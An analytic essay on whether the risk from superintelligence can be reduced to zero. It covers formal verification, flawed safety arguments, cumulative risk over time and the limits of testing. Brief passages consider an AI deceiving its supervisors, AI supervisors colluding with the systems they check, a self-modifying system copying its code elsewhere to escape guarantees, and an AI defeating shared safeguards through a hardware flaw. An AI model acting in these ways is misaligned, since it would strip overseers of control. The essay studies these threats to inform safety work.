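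Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that the verifier could handle a large neural network, whose inner workings they call "far too messy". They expect neural networks to discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools to rewrite them as ordinary code that comes with proofs. People have produced verified software on a modest scale, including seL4, the core of an operating system, but it took enormous effort. AI systems have become much better at writing formal proofs since 2023, which makes this part of the plan more plausible. But rewriting everything a large language model can do as readable code is a far bigger task, and better theorem provers can't correct a wrong model or a careless specification.

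### A sound proof about the wrong memory chip

A proof can be correct and still fail to protect anyone. The website of *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of the rowhammer attack. The attack works because a common type of memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that the chip must keep topping up, and the memory cells are so close together that rapid activity in one row can drain charge from the next.

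A proof that a program could never alter a protected memory cell would assume that a cell's contents change only when a program writes to it, which seems so obvious that few people would think to state it. This assumption is false on a vulnerable chip, so the conclusion could be wrong even if every step of the proof were valid. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

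Their remedy is to extend the proofs to hardware. Memory, sensors and processors would each come with a proof, based on physics, that the device meets its specification, and would reveal any tampering. Larger systems would then inherit the guarantees of their components. This would deal with rowhammer, now that engineers know about it. The unproven premises would then be that the assumed laws of physics are correct and that the factory built the chip as designed.

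The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Yampolskiy quotes in support of his view, objects that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the best current theories appear to be completely accurate within certain limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. This answers worries about quantum gravity well, but Rowhammer was caused by a known kind of electrical interference that an idealized description of the chip had left out. Such omissions are much more common than revolutions in physics.

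### The dispute over feasibility

Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, answered the plan's critics in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025). She considered an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantial critiques. The main complaint is that nobody can build a good enough world model. Formal verification has so far succeeded only on much narrower problems than the plan requires. For example, engineers used it to look for design errors in the computer that guided the Perseverance rover down to Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, which also depended on the parachute, the terrain and the weather.

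Biology is harder still, because a machine that refused to make dangerous DNA would seem to need a model of what any sequence does inside a human body. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls this "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and notes that scientists don't know what much of human RNA does. Omohundro replied in a comment under Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had meant for a biosafety board to list the permitted sequences, not for the machine to work out which ones are safe. The proof would show only that an AI could not make the machine produce a sequence that isn't on the list.

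That guarantee is useful and much easier to achieve, but it is weaker than the one in the 2023 paper, where the AI that designs molecules would hold back any design that was not "provably safe for humans". Here the board decides which sequences are safe, and the proof doesn't cover that decision. If the board approves a sequence that turns out to be dangerous, the machine will make it without violating the guarantee.

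Dickson also claimed that most supporters of the plan expect proofs that complex software in the physical world will never fail. Agustin Martinez Suñe called this unfair, because the 2024 paper's goal is a measurable limit on the probability of failure. Dickson's criticism does fit Tegmark and Omohundro's language about what is "provably impossible". Ammann makes no such claim. She argues that guaranteed safe AI deserves serious investment, but does not say that it is certain to succeed or would solve the whole problem.

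Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded, and in a comment on her post he called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build a cautious model of the world that still ruled out enough to be useful. He also objected that supporters use examples from closed, well-understood settings to argue that the plan is feasible, but say it is important because of AI systems that don't work in such settings. Another commenter replied that it was unfair to dismiss the research as "vaporware" less than a year after the paper appeared, with several funded projects under way.

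Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about the examples seems to me to describe the gap correctly, but it does not show that nobody can close the gap.

The gap is widest for superintelligence, because the system would act in the most open settings, among people who are hard to model.

### Proving that the risk is low

A weaker guarantee may be easier to get. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) consider AI that controls physical machines such as cars, medical devices and household robots. They distinguish between proving that a machine is safe in every possible scenario and proving that its probability of failure, which they call the residual risk, is below some threshold. They weight each scenario by how often it occurs, so a machine that fails only in rare scenarios can still meet the threshold.

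Suppose a car would crash in one in ten million of the situations it meets. No one could prove it safe in every scenario, since it would crash in some. But someone might prove that its failure rate is below one in a million, and engineers could then improve the car and prove a lower figure. The thresholds that He and colleagues mention include one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft and one per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects.

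This kind of proof allows statistical methods, but failures are hard to measure because they are rare. It also depends on knowing how often each scenario occurs. He and his colleagues estimate some frequencies from data, such as the behavior of ordinary drivers. Where people may react to the machine or try to defeat its safeguards, they assume the worst behavior that is reasonably possible.

Both methods are less reliable for a superintelligence, which could create situations that no earlier data cover. The "reasonable worst case" would also have to include strategies that no human has thought of. He and colleagues treat attacks on hardware and software as outside their subject, so a proof of the kind they describe could leave out rowhammer. Their approach is promising for cars, whose failures are mostly accidents, but much less so for a system that might look for ways past its safeguards.

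### The chance that the argument is wrong

Whatever a safety argument concludes, the argument itself may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include that possibility in an estimate of risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Here P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure a safety report gives, and P(X|not A) is the probability if the argument is flawed.

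Suppose a report calculates a one in a billion risk of disaster. Its readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. The total is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the figure in the report. Lowering the calculated risk to one in a trillion would make almost no difference to the total, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

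A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. Neither figure measures the reliability of a formal proof, and a computer-checked proof should contain far fewer errors of logic. But Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in calculation from mistakes in the model and the underlying theory, and a proof checker catches only mistakes in calculation. It would not have caught the error in Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

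The formula is the most general support for the zero-risk claim. If a proof shows that catastrophe is impossible, P(X|A) is zero, but P(X) is above zero for anyone who doubts the proof's assumptions even slightly. As with the coin under the hand, the remaining probability describes ignorance, because the system may be perfectly safe even though nobody is entitled to be certain of it.

The same reasoning applies to everything else, including dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil with the end of the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to cause a disaster than holding on to it, and the two risks cancel out. They also consider the objection that doubt about an argument could lower an estimate as easily as raise it. That is true of moderate estimates, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall.

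### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The heat could cause nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and if each fusion released enough energy to set off others, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was practically impossible, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that hot air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could replace it, even on assumptions that favored ignition. They still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

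In the formula, P(X|A) was close to zero, and almost all the risk came from the chance that the physicists had overlooked something. In 1954, designers at the same laboratory expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Ord and colleagues use the case to show that experts can get a model badly wrong even when they understand the theory and know that the stakes are high.

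This does not mean that the ignition calculation was likely to be wrong, or that an error in it would have meant disaster. An error matters only if it is large enough to reverse the conclusion. But the physicists could not have learned how large their errors were by running the experiment and then correcting any mistakes.

### The safety of particle colliders

Similar fears arose about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One was that it might produce "strangelets", clumps of a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the Earth into the same matter. The main reply was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. One influential analysis used this evidence to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

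Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that analysis. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk. The analysis did contain a flaw. Max Tegmark, who later proposed provably safe systems, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed it out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. They corrected for this effect using other evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, which still supported the analysis's conclusion.

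People also asked whether the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the collider's main safety analysis, spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10^-40. The paper objects that so small a number means little if the estimate itself may be wrong. Under the formula, even with a one in a trillion chance of a flaw in the analysis and a one in a million chance of disaster given a flaw, the total probability would be 10^-18, which is 10^22 times larger than 10^-40.

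To illustrate when the collider would be acceptable, Ord and colleagues set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people. If the chance of a flaw in the safety case was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below about 0.15 percent. They thought it would be overly bold to assume this without an argument. Physicists could fairly answer that most conceivable flaws would leave the Earth unharmed, since a disaster would require several further surprises about black holes. The disagreement is over the chance of disaster given a flaw, P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest to estimate.

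### How much independent arguments help

A second safety argument can reduce the risk that remains if the first one is wrong. In the earlier example, an argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If a second argument is equally reliable and its flaws are independent of the first one's, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the chance of disaster when the arguments fail is 1 in 100, the contribution to the risk falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million.

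Arguments are rarely so independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both rely on the same false assumption. The contribution to the risk is then at least 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million, so the second argument has reduced it only about tenfold. Adding more arguments with the same assumption could not bring it below one in a million. The 1 in 100 figure may also be too low here, because there is less reason for optimism once several arguments have failed together.

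The arguments in the black-hole analysis for the Large Hadron Collider were closer to being independent. The analysis argued that several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced black holes that stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they neither decayed nor kept their charge, the survival of dense stars called white dwarfs and neutron stars would show that the black holes could not consume the Earth quickly. Each argument covers cases in which the previous one fails, and the last uses observations of stars.

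Developers could combine safeguards for a superintelligence in the same way, using a proof, a monitor and an off switch. But if all three relied on the same kind of memory chip, an AI that discovered something like rowhammer might defeat them together. Separate hardware and teams would help. Ord and colleagues recommend that independent groups repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue team" assesses it. However, there is no equivalent of the cosmic rays, because we have no long record of superintelligences whose effects we could observe.

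The risk also depends on what the system would do if the safety argument were flawed. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000. The risk of disaster is then 1 in 100,000 if the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 in 100, and 1 in 2,000 if that chance is 1 in 2. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is the default, so they would put that chance close to certainty, which makes the risk almost as large as the chance of a flaw. Developers can lower the risk by making the argument more reliable, or by building a less powerful system that would do limited damage if the argument were wrong.

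## How small risks add up over time

A superintelligence that did no harm in its first year could still do harm in its second, and so could any successor or rival that people built later. Even a low yearly risk could therefore add up to a high total risk over centuries, which is one of the main arguments for the inadequacy claim. The total depends on whether the yearly risk rises, falls or stays the same.

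### From yearly risk to cumulative risk

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is p in every year that humanity lives to see. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − p, the chance of surviving two is (1 − p)^2, and the chance of surviving n is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one catastrophe within n years is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the probability of at least one catastrophe passes 50 percent after 69 years, reaches 63 percent after 100 and exceeds 99.99 percent after 1,000. If the yearly risk is one in a million, the probability takes about a million years to reach 63 percent. Risk also accumulates across systems. If 1,000 independent systems each carried a one-in-a-million risk per year, the combined risk would be about 0.1 percent a year, or 9.5 percent over a century.

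In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) warns against confusing the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over many. He discusses a calculation by Nick Bostrom, who assumed that humanity could live on Earth for another billion years and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth more than 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this cut in cumulative risk isn't small. A millionth of a percentage point is one in 100 million, and for humanity to have even that chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century has to be below about two in a million. He adds that people alive today can do something about the risk in nearby centuries but much less about the risk a thousand centuries from now. The builders of a superintelligence would be in the same position, since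 a promise of permanent safety would cover machines and governments that don't exist yet.

The formula also assumes that p is a known constant, so that surviving one year is no evidence about the risk in the next. This is doubtful when p reflects uncertainty about whether the systems are dangerous. Suppose a training method is equally likely to produce systems that are harmless or systems that carry a 2 percent risk of catastrophe every year. The risk in the first year is 1 percent on average. A constant 1 percent risk would add up to 63 percent over 100 years, but here the cumulative risk is 43 percent, and it never exceeds 50 percent however long the period. It grows more slowly because each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the systems are harmless.

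### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy also compared lasting control to perpetual motion when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how likely superintelligence was to destroy civilization within 100 years. The exchange appears in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. *Why They Disagree* breaks the argument he gave in that interview into eight premises:

1. A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
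2. Controlling a superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual safety machine.
3. AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves, and will interact with their environment and with malevolent people.
4. An existential failure allows no second chance.
5. To guarantee permanent safety, people would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug and keep it that way for a century or more.
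6. Nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely.
7. Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for systems that modify themselves.
8. A self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere in its environment, so no guarantee about its properties will last.

Yampolskiy concludes that the control problem is effectively unsolvable in the long run. He left the sixth premise unstated, so the language models that extracted the premises added it.

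The comparison with perpetual motion adds little to the other premises, because conservation of energy forbids a machine that does work forever without fuel, but no known law forbids a machine that stays safe while people inspect, repair and replace its parts. The demand for software without bugs is too strict, because most bugs never hurt anyone. The eighth premise is more troubling, because a proof about the code on one computer doesn't cover code that the system has copied to another, and any barrier against copying is one more safeguard that might fail.

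Together, the premises support the zero-risk claim by showing how hard it would be to guarantee safety forever. They don't establish how fast the risk would accumulate, which was the subject of Fridman's question about the next 100 years. A system with a constant yearly risk of one in a million would not be perpetually safe, but its cumulative risk over a century would be only 0.01 percent.

### Four ways to survive

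Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a fuller case for high cumulative risk in *AI Survival Stories*. They use "existential risk" to mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a future in which AI leaves people unable to make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI governs but people remain largely free in their personal lives. They consider this risk over a few thousand years.

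Instead of describing how AI might destroy humanity, they describe four ways in which it might not:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent anyone from building AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would lead to such AI.
- Alignment: powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people reliably detect and disable it.

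This approach shifts the burden of proof, because anyone who expects humanity to survive has to explain how. Cappelen and colleagues find difficulties in each survival story. Technical progress has been fast, and even millions of AIs at a human level might be enough to threaten humanity. A ban would have to last for thousands of years, even though each country and company would gain by breaking it. Alignment requires only that AI have no reason to destroy us, but competition for energy and other resources could give it one. Indifferent AI might not solve the problem either, because if a superintelligence left Earth without harming anyone, the laboratories would go back to building one that stayed and was useful. A commentator has since defended the alignment story, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne responded by returning to three of these difficulties, including the conflict between human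 and AI goals.

Their objections to oversight depend most directly on the passage of time:

- Bottlenecking: every safeguard depends at some point on something fallible, such as a human supervisor, a regulator or a shutdown switch.
- Perfection Barrier: small risks build up over thousands of years unless they are perfectly correlated, so long survival requires nearly perfect safety.
- Equilibrium Fluctuation: even if AI helps people make AI safer, danger and safety will not advance at the same pace. New capabilities will sometimes appear before anyone has safeguards for them, and enough of these dangerous periods would make destruction likely.

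Proponents of this argument doubt that developers would stop once they had a safe system. Its safety would encourage developers to build a more powerful one, and they might give up a little control for a large gain in power.

Bottlenecking limits what any single safeguard can achieve, but several independent safeguards or safety arguments are much less likely to all fail than any one of them. Cappelen and colleagues rely on this to estimate the overall risk, treating the four stories as slices of Swiss cheese. Humanity is destroyed only if the holes line up, meaning all four layers fail. If each layer has a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent. At 50 percent per layer it is 6.25 percent, and at 90 percent it is 0.01 percent. Someone who gives technical plateau a 10 percent chance, cultural plateau 20 percent, alignment 50 percent and oversight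 40 percent gets a risk of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent.

The probability assigned to each layer must be conditional, meaning the chance that the layer works given that all the earlier ones have failed. Suppose alignment and oversight would each work 90 percent of the time on their own. If their failures were independent, both would fail 1 percent of the time. But oversight is harder when alignment has failed, because the AI may then be trying to deceive its supervisors. If oversight worked only half the time in those cases, both would fail 5 percent of the time. If all four layers were 90 percent reliable but always failed in the same circumstances, the risk would be 10 percent, instead of the 0.01 percent expected from independent failures.

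Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least about 5 percent. To stay below 5 percent, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 percent chance must also believe that alignment or oversight has at least a 75 percent chance of saving humanity if the plateaus fail. The calculation shows what follows from people's estimates, but it doesn't show that those estimates are too high, and they still need evidence.

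The totals also include the chance that nobody ever builds dangerous AI. If superintelligence does exist, both plateaus have failed, and only alignment and oversight can still prevent catastrophe. If each has a 50 percent chance of working, the risk is 25 percent, four times the headline figure. The risk is 81 percent if each has a 10 percent chance of working, and 1 percent if each has a 90 percent chance.

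### When the total stays finite

A risk that never reaches zero doesn't have to end in catastrophe, because it may fall fast enough. Let p_1 be the risk in the first year, p_2 the risk in the second year given survival until then, and so on. The probability of surviving n years is

(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n).

If every yearly risk is below one, the probability of surviving forever is positive exactly when the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … is finite.

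The probability of surviving a risk p is 1 − p, which is never greater than e^(−p), where e is about 2.718. The probability of surviving all the risks so far is therefore at most e^(−S), where S is their sum. If S grows without limit, the probability of survival falls to zero.

If the sum of the yearly risks is finite, then after some year the remaining risks add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe in any stretch of years is at most the sum of the risks in it, so if humanity reaches that year, it has a better than even chance of surviving all the years that follow. Humanity also has some chance of reaching that year, because only finitely many years come before it and each leaves some chance of survival. The chance of surviving indefinitely is therefore above zero.

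Suppose, for example, that librarians keep copies of a book in separate buildings, each of which has a 10 percent chance of burning down in any year. They start with one building, add another every year, and replace whatever burns as long as one copy survives. In year t, the chance of losing every copy is 0.1^t. These risks add up to about 11 percent, so the book has about an 89 percent chance of lasting forever, even though no building is ever safe. This requires the fires to be independent and the library to grow without end, but no physical law like the conservation of energy rules it out.

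The cumulative risk depends heavily on how quickly the annual risk falls. The following table shows the cumulative risk, with a first-year risk of 1 percent in every case.

| Risk in later years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| Falls to 1%/t in year t | 5.1% | 7.2% | 13% | 100% |
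| Halves every year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If a yearly risk of 1 percent halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 2 percent. If the risk in year t is instead 1%/t, the sum grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually. But the sum grows so slowly that the cumulative risk takes about 7 × 10^29 years to reach one half, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. A proof that catastrophe is certain eventually may therefore give almost no information about the next thousand years. The cumulative risk can also be high when the sum is finite. A risk that starts at 50 percent and halves every year leads to catastrophe 71 percent of the time.

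The condition also shows a problem with a standard that Yampolskiy proposed. The forum post *designing for perpetual control* quotes him as doubting that anyone could build a device to "always guarantee that the new iteration is just as safe". If the first version carries any risk, a series of versions that are each just as safe as the last will eventually fail. Permanent survival requires later versions to become safer quickly, though none of them has to be perfect.

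If every tenth year brings a new capability and a 1 percent risk, with no risk in between, the cumulative risk reaches 63 percent after 1,000 years and keeps rising toward 100 percent. But if the dangerous years become rarer, arriving in years 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, only 20 occur in the first million years, and the cumulative risk is 18 percent. The argument in Equilibrium Fluctuation therefore holds only if dangerous periods keep coming at a fairly steady rate and don't become much milder.

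### What could make the risk fall

AI systems might do more and more of the safety research, including searching for flaws in their successors. This would lower the risk only if they improved safeguards faster than they created new dangers. In the library example, the risk falls because the buildings burn independently. AI systems trained by similar methods might share the same blind spots, so adding more of them as supervisors would reduce the risk less. The supervisors might also cooperate with the systems they are supposed to check.

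Economic growth could also reduce the risk. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which a society divides its workers between producing goods and improving safety. As people become richer, further goods add less to their welfare and they have more to lose from a disaster, so a rational society shifts workers from producing goods to improving safety. Under certain assumptions, the risk then falls exponentially toward zero, as in the halving example, and humanity has a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

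Thorstad considers this the best argument that a dangerous period will end, but still doubts it. The model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the risk from AI comes mainly from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect one toward it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety. In practice, each country would prefer others to pay, and competing AI developers have the same incentive to underspend because they keep much of the profit from a powerful system while everyone shares its risks.

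A third possibility is that a superintelligence itself ends the danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risks, such as a large asteroid impact, which accumulate for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come from a single event. The paper classifies the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk, on the grounds that it would lead either to catastrophe or to a machine powerful enough to prevent all later catastrophes.

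That classification depends on the paper's definition of an aligned superintelligence as one that is not itself a source of existential risk, so no risk remains to accumulate once it exists. A real system might pass every test in its first year and still change later, as Yampolskiy fears. It would also have to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, which would give it, or the people who controlled it, extraordinary and lasting power. If its goals were slightly wrong, its ability to resist change would preserve the mistake. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether superintelligence is mainly a step risk or a state risk, and nobody has evidence from an actual case.

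The value of safety work depends greatly on how long the risk lasts. Thorstad considers an action that cuts this century's risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk stays at 20 percent per century forever, the action is worth only a tenth of a century of human life, because later dangers soon destroy most of what it saved. If the risk stays at 20 percent for two centuries and then drops to 0.01 percent, the same action is worth about 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the value falls back to about a tenth of a century. Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the danger.

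### The risk of a world without superintelligence

Even if nobody ever built a superintelligence, humanity would still face risks such as asteroids, nuclear war and engineered diseases, and the cumulative-risk formula applies to them too. Thorstad calls the danger from all other sources background risk, and shows that it limits the benefit of removing any single threat. Suppose, for illustration, that the total risk is 20 percent per century and AI accounts for half of it. If the total stays constant, humanity can expect to survive another four centuries on average. If the risk from AI were eliminated, the remaining 10 percent per century would still limit the average to nine centuries.

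A superintelligence that ended all other risks could be worth some danger to people who care about the very long run. Suppose background risk is 1 percent per century, and building a superintelligence carries a single 10 percent risk but removes all others if it goes well. Building it would give humanity a 90 percent chance of survival. Without it, the chance of survival would fall to 90 percent after about 1,050 years and keep falling. This result depends heavily on the assumption that success removes all other risks, since a superintelligence that left the background risk at 1 percent per century would only add to the danger.

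Background risk is also a much weaker objection to delay than to a permanent ban. If waiting a century reduced the risk from building superintelligence from 10 percent to 5 percent, and the background risk over that century were 1 percent, humanity's chance of survival would rise from 90 percent to about 94 percent (0.99 × 0.95). Waiting would increase the chance of survival as long as each century lowered the risk from building by at least about one percentage point.

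### Whether safeguards make the eventual failure worse

If failure is only a matter of time, safeguards might do harm by postponing it until AI is more powerful. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2025), which has the subtitle *A Climb to Armageddon?*, begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so anyone who gives it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death. They make the corresponding argument about AI from four premises:

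1. An AI safety failure, such as an event that directly kills 10,000 people or more, is certain to occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. AI will be more powerful, on average, when it first fails if people provide safeguards than if they don't.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people shouldn't provide AI safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle because it is apparently sound but its conclusion is highly implausible, and they invite readers to decide which premise is false. They don't apply the argument to every safeguard, since locking a front door, for example, doesn't help burglars become more dangerous.

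An optimist can reject the first premise, because if the yearly risks have a finite sum, failure is not certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer with the same three obstacles as in *AI Survival Stories*, and add that safety needs much finer control than harm does. Finer control can be disproportionately hard to achieve, just as hitting the inner tenth of a dartboard's bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. A powerful machine, however, can do great damage by acting at random.

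The argument can hold even if a later catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose that without safeguards, AI will certainly cause an early accident that kills 10,000 people, after which everyone abandons the technology. With safeguards, there is no early accident, but there is a 1 percent chance that a later system kills all eight billion people alive. The expected loss with safeguards is 80 million lives, 8,000 times the early accident's death toll, so the safeguards seem to do far more harm than good even though they work 99 percent of the time.

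This comparison holds only if the first failure would end the development of AI. Unlike a climber who stops after breaking bones, developers could repair the fault and continue. Without safeguards, the world could then suffer both the early accident and the later catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If the police can save only the village, doing so makes the first successful attack 15 times as large. Saving the village is still right, because it saves 2,000 lives and causes no additional deaths.

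They reply that an AI catastrophe isn't inevitable in the way those attacks are, and that an early accident might lead people to prevent it. If so, the conclusion depends on how societies respond to accidents, which none of the four premises covers. *AI Survival Stories* gives examples on both sides. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and reactor accidents made nuclear plants much harder to build. But car accidents kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and governments have banned neither cars nor polluting machines in general. None of the successful responses has lasted anywhere near 1,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues add that an accident would probably have to be clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to fix with a small change, to lead to a ban.

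Cappelen and colleagues also discuss mitigation, which limits the damage of a failure as a net limits the damage of a fall. They object that mitigation could make the timing of failures less predictable, which would increase the average damage if damage grows steeply with time. For example, suppose damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A certain failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, but an equal chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. But they concede that some measures, such as handles fixed to the cliff, both prevent failures and soften them, and that these could be a good idea even if they let the climber go higher.

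The argument has less force once a system is powerful enough to cause extinction. The paper illustrates this in a footnote with a climber who is already at a fatal height and gains nothing by falling sooner. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI might do something even worse than cause extinction, such as torture people forever. But if extinction is the worst realistic outcome, safeguards on a superintelligence can't make its failure worse, only later or less likely. The argument therefore applies mainly to safeguards on weaker systems that help developers reach superintelligence.

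The climbing analogy also omits the option of stopping. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *ai safety a climb to armageddon* objects that the central safety measure is a halt to development, which is unlike the climber's chalk. A halt would keep AI from becoming more powerful, so the third premise doesn't apply to it. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention a ban on some kinds of research as one policy their argument might support.

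The argument is right that safeguards can be dangerous when they make AI more useful or more trusted, and so attract money for stronger systems. Whether such a safeguard reduces risk overall depends on how developers respond. If it cuts the risk of every system to a tenth, but developers then deploy a system 20 times as dangerous as the old one with the same safeguard, the risk is double what it was before the safeguard.

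## What testing can show about rare failures

Calculating cumulative risk requires a figure for the risk in each period. The most direct way to get one is to run the system many times and count its failures. This works well for common failures, since a failure that occurs in one task in 20 will soon appear in testing. Rare failures are much harder to measure, because even a long test may not produce any.

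### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes n test tasks without failing. Assume that the tasks are independent of one another and representative of the tasks it will face in use. If its true probability of failure per task is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would have made the record less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

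(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so after n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the probability of failure is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three.

To support a claim of at most one failure in a million tasks, developers need about 3 million trials without a failure. If the system fails once, they need about 4.7 million trials in total. Many systems that meet the standard would still fail this test. A system that fails once in a million tasks on average has only a 5 percent chance of completing 3 million without a failure, and one that is ten times safer has a 74 percent chance. The standard is also modest for a widely used product, since a model with that failure rate would fail about 1,000 times a day if it handled a billion daily requests.

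For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 34 years. If the failure is a catastrophe, the trials must also take place in a simulation or behind barriers that would contain the damage, so the result depends on how closely those conditions resemble real use.

The bound 3/n never reaches zero, so no number of clean trials can prove that a system carries no risk. But the bound is only an upper limit on the risk consistent with those trials, and a system with a clean record may be perfectly safe.

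### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

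*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for its first failure. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

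Programmers can also fix the faults that testing finds, and they might try to predict the final failure rate from the pace of improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

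Progress from testing and fixing bugs slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can provide confidence in the repair only through another long period without failures.

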